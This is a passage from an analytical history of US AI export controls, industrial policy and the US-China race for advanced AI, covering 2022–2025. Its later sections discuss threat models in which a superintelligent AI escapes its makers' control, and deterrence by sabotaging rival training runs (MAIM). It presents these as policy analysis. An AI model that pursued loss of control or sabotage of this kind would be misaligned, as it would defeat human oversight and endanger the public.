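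The department also restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 entities, mostly Chinese, to its list of restricted buyers. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. Reuters had reported in August that Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung memory chips in case of new controls.

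### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Biden left office, his administration extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. It also argued that the national interest required technological leadership in AI, and that American developers might need to build large data centres abroad to keep that lead.

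Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) summarises the three tiers into which the rule sorted countries. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, were largely exempt. About 120 other countries faced caps on the chips they could get. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries could not get any.

Each country in the middle tier could import chips with a combined score of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, according to LexBlog. Dividing by the H100's score gives about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its allowance by agreeing to protect the chips to American standards. Small orders didn't count towards the cap. The regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lets each buyer import chips with a combined score of up to 26.9 million a year under this exception, or about 1,700 H100s.

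Large cloud companies could build data centres outside these caps if they met security conditions and limits on location. American companies had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and could place no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the allied group. These limits served the race argument more directly than the earlier controls because they governed where American companies could put their own computers as well as what China could buy.

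The government also restricted the export of AI models for the first time. The control applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights (trained parameters) private, if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that sending weights abroad raised the risk of theft even when the buyer was a trusted company in an allied country.

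Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), the administration also argued that the rule would have harmed relations with other countries, and promised not to enforce it while working on a replacement. Because companies never had to comply, nobody can know whether the caps would have reduced smuggling or driven customers to Chinese suppliers.

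### The CHIPS and Science Act

Alongside the controls, which were meant to hold China back, Biden subsidized chipmaking in the United States. The CHIPS and Science Act, which he signed on 9 August 2022, provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion to help companies build and equip factories. Companies could also claim a tax credit worth 25 percent of their investment in chip factories. Sullivan boasted that the act invested more than the Manhattan Project had cost, adjusted for inflation.

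The act tied the subsidies to competition with China by generally barring recipients from expanding advanced chipmaking there for ten years. But in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution* (2024), Sullivan presented the Biden administration's economic policy as a response to inequality, climate change, a weaker industrial base and vulnerable supply chains as well as geopolitical competition.

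By the end of 2024 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $7.9 billion to Intel, $6.6 billion to TSMC, $6.2 billion to Micron and $4.7 billion to Samsung. The subsidies went to factories in the United States, including those of two foreign companies, TSMC and Samsung. This made sense if the danger was a blockade or invasion of Taiwan, but it did less to keep American companies ahead of foreign ones. TSMC's Arizona plant began making 4-nanometre chips around the end of 2024, two years after its factories in Taiwan had started making more advanced 3-nanometre chips.

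In December 2024 Raimondo, whose department ran both policies, told the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that the CHIPS Act would do more than the export controls. Her position was close to the NSCAI's view that out-innovating China mattered most, and differed from the view in Sullivan's speech.

### What critics said, and how officials answered

Industry complained first about how the government had made the 2022 rule. Companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and that smaller exporters would give up lawful sales to be safe. They wanted consultation before new rules and more time to adapt. Officials replied that six months' notice would have let Chinese factories buy key tools and stockpile parts, but they simplified some of the calculations in 2023.

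Lost revenue was a larger concern, because chip companies pay for research out of their sales. In August 2022, when the government first required Nvidia to get licences for the A100 and H100, the company warned that it could lose $400 million in sales in one quarter. Lam Research expected the October rule to cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would replace American products.

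The Bureau of Industry and Security said it shared the concern about acting alone and intended to keep the controls as focused as possible. Nvidia's later results weaken the claim that the controls would leave it short of money for research. China and the other restricted countries had been providing 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue, but demand elsewhere grew so fast that its total data-centre revenue more than tripled in the year to January 2024. Toolmakers had no comparable growth in demand to make up for the customers they lost.

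Allied governments resented having to follow rules written in Washington. The United States imposed its controls in October 2022 and then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own toolmakers, which they did in the second half of 2023. Until then, ASML could sell China machines that American companies could not have supplied. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, though many of those machines were for older generations of chips, which the controls did not cover.

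The AI Diffusion Rule caused more offence because it ranked friendly countries. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, and the European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. Poland, Israel and India were among the countries facing caps. Nvidia opposed the rule, and Transformer reports that the company argued America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic supported the rule. Officials could respond that it exempted small orders and allowed higher caps for governments that signed security agreements, but a country that considered itself an ally might reasonably ask why it had to apply.

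Critics also worried that the controls would provoke China. Sullivan later said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from becoming a conflict.

The objection that mattered most for the race was that the controls would drive China to develop the technology it could no longer buy. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, made this argument in January 2023. That August, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC. SMIC had used older lithography machines rather than extreme ultraviolet ones. Raimondo told Congress she had no evidence that SMIC could make such chips at scale. In May 2024 Beijing set up a new state chip fund worth 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, nearly as much as the CHIPS Act provided.

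China had been subsidising its chipmakers long before 2022, so the new fund does not show how much the controls added to that support. But the controls did give Huawei and SMIC customers who could no longer lawfully buy the best chips elsewhere. Previously, a Chinese AI developer had little reason to buy a worse chip from Huawei when it could order Nvidia's best. Supporters of the controls were betting that, without the best foreign tools, Chinese factories would still take many years to catch up.

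## 2023 to early 2025: The case for reaching advanced AI before China

Between June 2023 and November 2024, as the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, an investor, a former OpenAI researcher, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a commission that advises Congress all argued that the United States had to win the race for advanced AI. They disagreed about who should build it and what the lead should be used for.

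### Five versions of the argument

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, when some leading AI researchers were warning that the technology could wipe out humanity. In *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, Shin (2023) reports that Andreessen wrote it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Andreessen dismissed most of the feared harms. He accepted that criminals would misuse AI but thought people could use it to defend themselves (Fortune, 2023).

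He argued that the greatest danger was China coming to dominate AI worldwide, because the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to control its own people and means to export that system through telecoms networks, foreign loans and apps such as TikTok. He said the West should drive its own AI to "absolute global dominance" first. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted companies to build aggressively without government interference and open-source AI to spread without barriers.

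Fear of China alone does not justify these policies, because Chinese labs can download open models too. Aschenbrenner noted a year later that Yi-34B, a Chinese model, seemed to copy the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 almost line for line. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which gain from light regulation and free models. He also knew that the argument worked well on officials. Mollman (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* that Andreessen's conversations in Washington "go very differently" once China comes up.

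Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most detailed case in June 2024, in an essay series called Situational Awareness. OpenAI had fired him that April, in his telling for showing a safety document to outside experts. He launched a fund for investing in AGI alongside the 165-page series, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

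1. AGI is plausible by 2027, and AI systems that do AI research will soon turn it into superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a state with a lead of a year or more could defeat any rival, even a nuclear one.
3. China can still compete, by building more power plants and data centres and by stealing American methods.
4. A dictator with superintelligence might never lose power, because robot police and soldiers do not rebel.
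5. The United States must therefore keep its lead, starting with much better security at its AI labs.

Aschenbrenner did not think private companies could be trusted to develop advanced AI. In "IV. The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would take charge by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts like those it has with Boeing, and that the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge. He argued that a start-up cannot keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. He was confident that competing start-ups would handle the safety problems worse than a government project would, but not that the government would handle them well.

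His fund stood to profit if investors came to share his forecast, though a government takeover of the labs might have cost those investors money. Kannegieter (2024) argued in Lawfare that the claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That criticism was fair in 2024, but AI has since begun to speed up AI research, and forecasting AGI around 2027 no longer seems far-fetched.

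Sam Altman made his version of the case in the Washington Post in July 2024, in *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*. He described two possible futures, one in which the United States and its allies develop AI and spread its benefits, and another in which authoritarian states use it to expand their power. "There is no third option", he wrote. He argued that Washington had to act because the American lead was not guaranteed. In Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he complained that Washington was not being serious enough.

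Altman asked for joint work on security, public-private partnerships to build data centres and power supply, and a clear policy on AI exports. He also suggested an international body to set norms, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* detected an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman was asking for help with OpenAI's largest expense, computing power. His choice between two futures leaves out others, such as one in which American companies keep most of the benefits, or one in which nobody controls the AI.

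Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good AI might do, but one part covers geopolitics. Amodei saw no reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since it helps with propaganda and surveillance. He therefore argued that democracies needed the upper hand when powerful AI arrived. He proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the RAND research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking tools from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the contest.

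Amodei hoped that even a temporary lead might become a lasting one, an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In a note to the essay, he predicted that AI's ability to build better AI would have a smaller effect than people imagine, so the coalition would have to use diplomacy to make its lead last. By September 2026 he was alarmed by how large that effect had become, and he now wants binding regulation like that for cars, aircraft and drugs. His company would gain from a policy that denied chips to its Chinese competitors.

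The most official statement of this case came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners wanted leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies to receive multiyear contracts, and AI-related goods to receive a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill an order before any lower-rated or commercial one. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

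The Commission defined AGI as systems that match people in every kind of thinking and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. The recommendation included no safety conditions. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that everyone was heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". He expected the government to work through contracts with AI companies and said the Commission had largely left the details to the executive branch. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was a senior adviser to the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir.

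| | Role of the state | Safety | Purpose of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Let companies build; help them win abroad | Most fears are mistaken | Stop China's system of control from spreading |
| Aschenbrenner | Take charge of the leading labs | Extreme risks; spend part of the lead on them | Get through the transition, then enforce safety rules on other states |
| Altman | Help with infrastructure, security and exports | Industry safeguards and international norms | Spread AI's benefits on democratic terms |
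| Amodei | Work closely with companies; restrict China's chips | Mostly left to his other writing | Gain military superiority and draw other countries into the coalition |
| The Commission | Pay companies and give them priority for supplies | Absent from the recommendation | Get to AGI first |

Much of the disagreement about the government's role comes from different ideas of what AI is. Letting companies release superintelligence freely, as Andreessen wanted, would be reckless if it is a weapon, but moving researchers to a secure government site would probably ruin AI if it is an industry. The Commission named its plan after the Manhattan Project, a secret government weapons programme, although the plan was mainly to fund private companies.

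### From a lead of months to lasting dominance

All five rely to some degree on an early lead becoming a lasting one, but only Aschenbrenner explained at length how this might happen. His example was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but an American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and over 3,000 tanks. Situational Awareness attributes this difference to the coalition's technology, which was 20 to 30 years ahead.

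If AI makes progress ten times faster, a lead of two or three years is equivalent to 20 or 30 years at the old pace, which is why Aschenbrenner's estimate of "a year or two or three" matters. At the same rate, a three-month lead is equivalent to only two and a half years, which would be useful but much smaller than the gap in the Gulf War. For three months to equal 20 years, progress would have to be 80 times faster than normal.

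The tenfold figure has some support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. This supports the claim that a lead of years would be decisive, but not that a lead of months would be.

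Aschenbrenner also thought a lead of months could be enough because a very fast intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one, might take AI from human level to far beyond it in that time. The more advanced system might hack and disable an enemy's forces before anyone had built a new weapon.

Faster progress does not necessarily lengthen the lead. If a Chinese lab goes through the same explosion six months after an American one, it reaches every level of capability six months later. The lead is still six months, although the gap in capability is enormous while progress is fastest. Once the American lab runs into a limit, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, the Chinese lab starts to catch up. The American advantage lasts only if the United States has more of the scarce inputs or uses those six months to stop its rival.

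#### Turning research into power

The coalition in the Gulf War had already deployed its better weapons and trained soldiers to use them, whereas a lab with a highly capable model has done neither. Rendall and colleagues note that sceptics argue even the best ideas must still go through procurement, production and use. Aschenbrenner expected robots to build factories that build more robots, which would remove much of this delay. But people would have to build the first factories, and a rival would be advancing in the meantime. Hacking is the shortest route from a better model to military power because it needs the least new equipment.

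Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence could find submarines with better sensors, send tiny drones to sabotage missile launchers, and build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. The attacker would also have to destroy nearly every warhead. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600, so an American strike that destroyed 99 percent of them would leave at least six, and nobody could rehearse the strike under real conditions. A president might not risk several cities on an AI system's forecast, however capable the system was.

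#### Following and stealing

A lead is also worth less if the follower can copy the leader. Aschenbrenner argued that China could make chips good enough for AI with its 7-nanometre process, and that electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B performed two to three times worse for the money than an equivalent Nvidia chip, but thought Beijing could afford the extra cost.

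He worried more about theft. He thought someone could explain the essential methods for building AGI in an hour-long call, and that Chinese engineers already had the practical skill to use them. If a spy stole a model's weights, China would not even need to build the model itself. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on a year's work on how to secure such a project, concluded that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

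If both are right, much of the American lead may last only until China decides to steal it. Aschenbrenner drew this conclusion, which is why he put lab security ahead of almost everything else. But a stolen model needs compute to run, so a thief with far fewer chips could run fewer automated researchers.

### A model of the race

The case for a lead is partly about safety. In 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to work out how much caution competing AI developers would give up in order to win. Their model has these variables:

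- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- *s* is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The larger µ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners in deciding who wins.

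In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader has 0.8, the follower has 0.5, and enmity is 1. If the leader took full precautions, it would score −0.2, and the follower could win with precautions just below 0.7. The leader would respond by cutting its precautions, and the follower would cut its own again. The cuts stop only when the follower has no precautions left and scores 0.5. The leader can match that score with precautions of 0.3, and the leader wins ties in the model, so the chance of a disaster is 70 percent.

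If enmity is halved to 0.5, the follower values the leader's success at half its own. When the leader sets its precautions at 0.6, letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the follower. To win, the follower would have to cut its own precautions to just under 0.3, which would be worth no more to it, so it has no reason to cut that far. The chance of a disaster falls to 40 percent. In both cases the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to 1.

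In general the teams' capabilities are random, and what the teams know about them matters. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A small cut in precautions raises that chance by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases when the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), so each team chooses that level of safety, or full safety if the figure exceeds 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each chooses 0.5.

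With µ at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Adding teams increases it in all of these examples, but can reduce it if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. If µ rises to 2 with two hostile teams, the three risks fall to 0, 33 and 42 percent.

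In this model, surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' progress. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Spying on a rival's progress can therefore raise the risk for everyone. But countries also need information about each other to trust an agreement, and the three researchers acknowledge that secrecy could make agreements harder to reach.

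#### Does a clear leader have more room for caution?

The model supports a common reply to people who worry that racing is unsafe, which is that a larger lead allows more precaution if everyone can see who is ahead. Situational Awareness makes the same point. Aschenbrenner thought the United States might need to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control. A country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after that pause, while a country with a two-month lead would be four months behind. Amodei's 2026 plan for slowing AI development rests on the same reasoning.

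In the model, however, the lead that matters is the one over the next team, whatever its nationality. An American lab two years ahead of China and two weeks ahead of another American lab therefore has a lead of only two weeks. Aschenbrenner's plan to merge the labs would solve this problem, but Andreessen wanted as many companies as possible to build AI as fast as they could, and the Commission did not say how its contractors should coordinate.

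In the model, enmity affects safety as much as the lead does. If a policy increases the leader's margin from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, safety stays at 0.4. Chip controls might similarly increase both, though nobody has measured enmity between countries on such a scale. The leader in the model also uses its whole margin for precautions, because it wants only to win safely. A real government or company might use the margin to get further ahead instead. Teams in the model also cannot steal from or attack each other.

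### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, published a few weeks after the Commission's report, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. They accepted, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They added that for the advantage to be decisive, military capability would have to jump very suddenly and make nuclear deterrence useless. If it improved gradually, other states could keep up.

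On these assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but the argument for racing assumes that China does. The United States might hide the project, which would be very difficult because the data centres are so large. Or China might expect to win the race, in which case the American lead could not be very large.

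Chinese leaders would not want a nuclear war either, but they might believe they could keep an attack limited by using hackers or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories. Amodei's talk of an "eternal 1991" would give Beijing and Moscow good reason to worry. Aschenbrenner agrees in a footnote that states would have a big incentive to disable enemy computing clusters before the leader pulled away for good.

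The danger exists even if superintelligence would not deliver such an advantage. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. They also worry that a race would encourage states to hand over nuclear decisions to AI. And because AI is hard to measure, two governments could assess the same situation and each conclude that it would win.

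Katzke and Futerman also object that the US might lose control of the AI. A system that could overpower the Chinese military could presumably overpower the American one too, and its makers would find it hardest to control during the sudden jump in capability that makes it decisive. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, similarly criticized Amodei's entente strategy as contrary to American security interests, mainly because researchers seemed likely to build AGI before they learned how to control it.

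Even an obedient superintelligence would give whoever commanded it enormous power at home. Aschenbrenner would put it under the US government, whose courts, laws and military traditions have restrained the use of nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman doubt that democratic checks would survive. Those checks depend partly on people who can refuse orders, as Aschenbrenner says of American generals. He fears AI police and soldiers in China because they would not refuse, but he does not explain why American AI police and soldiers would be different.

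Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose holding back together is worth 3 to each country, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and holding back while the other races 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. But if racing alone is worth 4, as in a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that superintelligence fits the first case because even the winner risks war, loss of control and the end of its own political system. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

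The numbers depend on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is. Aschenbrenner thinks the temptation to cheat on a deal would be too strong. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals because each still had thousands of warheads, so a little cheating would not have given either side a decisive advantage. A secret crash programme in AI could do so if a lead of a few months meant total victory. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win.

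Katzke and Futerman rely on inspection, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This is the weakest part of their argument. In 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence build models for millions of customers, so an inspector would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from an ordinary product. Their case against racing is also compatible with much of existing American policy. They do not oppose trying to keep a general lead in technology, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence and describe as the dominant view in Washington.

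### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, and Wang was running the Pentagon contractor Scale AI. The paper proposed using the threat of attack. It opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, arguing that China would notice it and respond, perhaps by force.

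Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the major powers already faced what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state made a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The rivals could start with spying and covert interference, such as quietly spoiling a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on power plants or data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would make such a bid. To keep the arrangement stable, they wanted governments to agree on what each step would involve and to build large data centres away from cities. They also wanted tighter control of AI chips and model weights, to keep them from terrorists, and more chipmaking in the United States in case China attacked Taiwan.

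The proposal accepts Katzke and Futerman's point about war, and it doesn't require trusting a treaty, since a state needs only to be able to damage its rival's project. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state following this plan would have to act first, against an unfinished project it knew about only through intelligence. A government that waited too long would face the superintelligence it had meant to prevent, while one that acted too early might start a war over an ordinary commercial model. Rendall and colleagues describe measurements of AI capability as imprecise and frequently wrong, which makes it difficult to set a threshold that both sides would recognise. A better training method might also be undetectable from outside the data centre.

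If sabotage is as easy as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe, a wide lead offers less protection than Aschenbrenner hoped. A country that is two years behind and believes that losing would be permanent has more reason to attack than one that is two months behind, which might prefer to keep racing. The leader might therefore never get the two years it was counting on for safety work.

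## 2025: DeepSeek, deregulation and the race as industrial policy

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump began his second term, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model roughly as good as OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier. Until then, the question of how long an American lead could last had been mostly theoretical. American companies soon cited DeepSeek when they asked for looser copyright rules and protection from state laws, and the Trump administration made winning the race the official aim of its AI policy.

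### What DeepSeek released, and what it cost

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, an ordinary language model that it had released in December 2024 and trained mostly to predict text. It added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers and learns to reason at length before it replies. Anyone could download R1 and build on it under a permissive licence, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), but DeepSeek did not release the training data.

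Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, reported that American shares lost over $1 trillion in value on 27 January. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent. Investors were reacting to news that DeepSeek had trained its model for less than $6 million.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates that figure by multiplying the GPU-hours used to train V3 on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calculates the cost of R1's reinforcement learning in the same way.

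| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, a first reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

DeepSeek said the V3 figure left out its earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips.

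Within those limits the figure is believable. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word) for every parameter in use. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Over 2.66 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, or a third of the H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard scaling formulas and gets a similar answer, 2.5 million hours.

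DeepSeek's engineers reduced the delays caused by the H800's deliberately slow connections by writing software that sends data between chips while the chips are still calculating.

Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, accepted the $6 million figure but thought people were comparing it with the wrong thing. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost Anthropic a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions, and was still much better at real programming work. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, and put V3 about a factor of two behind the best American models. On those assumptions, a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier, so DeepSeek was at best on trend. The company also reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion, although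 it trained V3 on only 2,048. Amodei did see something new in a Chinese company being the first to show the expected fall in cost.

### One event, two lessons

David Sacks wrote on X that R1 showed Trump was right to rescind Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, because the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*.

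The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. OpenAI released o1 while the order was in force, and DeepSeek took four months to match the model, which is poor evidence that the order was holding OpenAI back. Sacks himself still put the American lead at three to six months in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so DeepSeek is very unlikely to have influenced the decision.

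Amodei drew a lesson about chips, and he too had already held that view. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. If China could get the chips, he argued, it and the United States would both have such AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more talent and money to AI's military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while.

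He argued that DeepSeek's chips did not show that the controls had failed. Many were probably H800s shipped before the October 2023 ban, or H20s, which remained legal. A million chips at the price DeepSeek had paid would cost $20 billion, and a purchase that large would be much harder to hide. He also argued that better methods did not make chips less important, because a company that learns to train a model for half the price will spend the same money on a better model.

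Other commentators concluded that the controls were futile because they forced Chinese engineers to innovate. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had not faced a much worse chip shortage than American labs had. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent and might need another year or two to have a substantial effect. If he was right, R1 came out too early to be much evidence of whether the controls work.

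Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". But when a reporter asked whether it threatened national security, he said no and called it "a very good development" because AI would be cheaper than people had thought, according to the Internet Governance Project (2025).

### What the companies asked for

In February 2025 the White House invited proposals for an AI Action Plan. In its submission, OpenAI (2025) conceded that DeepSeek's R1 model was at best equal to several American models, but took it as a sign that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". The submission mentions China more than 30 times and, as Transformer points out, invokes the rivalry in every policy proposal. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had been seeking before DeepSeek became well known.

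One of these was a declaration that training AI on copyrighted work counts as fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would ignore copyright anyway, so if American companies had to respect it, "the race for AI is effectively over". The asymmetry is real, but American companies could still get data by paying for it. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, after a judge ruled that training on books was itself fair use, and it has since built some of the strongest models in the world.

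OpenAI also wanted relief from state laws. It counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. It proposed that companies voluntarily share information with the federal government in return for protection from state rules on the safety of frontier models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Google also asked the federal government to override such laws.

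Anthropic (2025) also wrote of maintaining American "dominance", but none of its six recommendations concerned copyright or state law. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (Covarrubias, 2025) lists them as more government capacity to test models, tighter export controls, better security at AI labs, more electricity, faster adoption by federal agencies and closer tracking of AI's economic effects. Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of power, about 4 percent of American grid capacity. It considered these steps urgent because it expected AI to match the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027.

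OpenAI wanted export controls to keep the three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had not been repealed, but to open the top tier to any country that committed to "democratic AI principles" and was unlikely to let chips leak to China. Countries in that tier would face no export caps. OpenAI described every country except China and its few allies as the "Total Addressable Market", a term companies use for everyone who might buy a product.

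### What the government did

| Request | Who made it | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair use for AI training | OpenAI | Left to the courts |
| Power and data centres | Both | An order to speed up permits |
| Protection from state laws | OpenAI | A moratorium failed in Congress; an executive order followed |
| Faster government adoption | Both | Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI |
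| Easier exports to friendly countries | OpenAI | AI Diffusion Rule rescinded; a programme to promote exports |
| Government testing of models | Anthropic | Voluntary testing by CAISI, the government's AI testing body |

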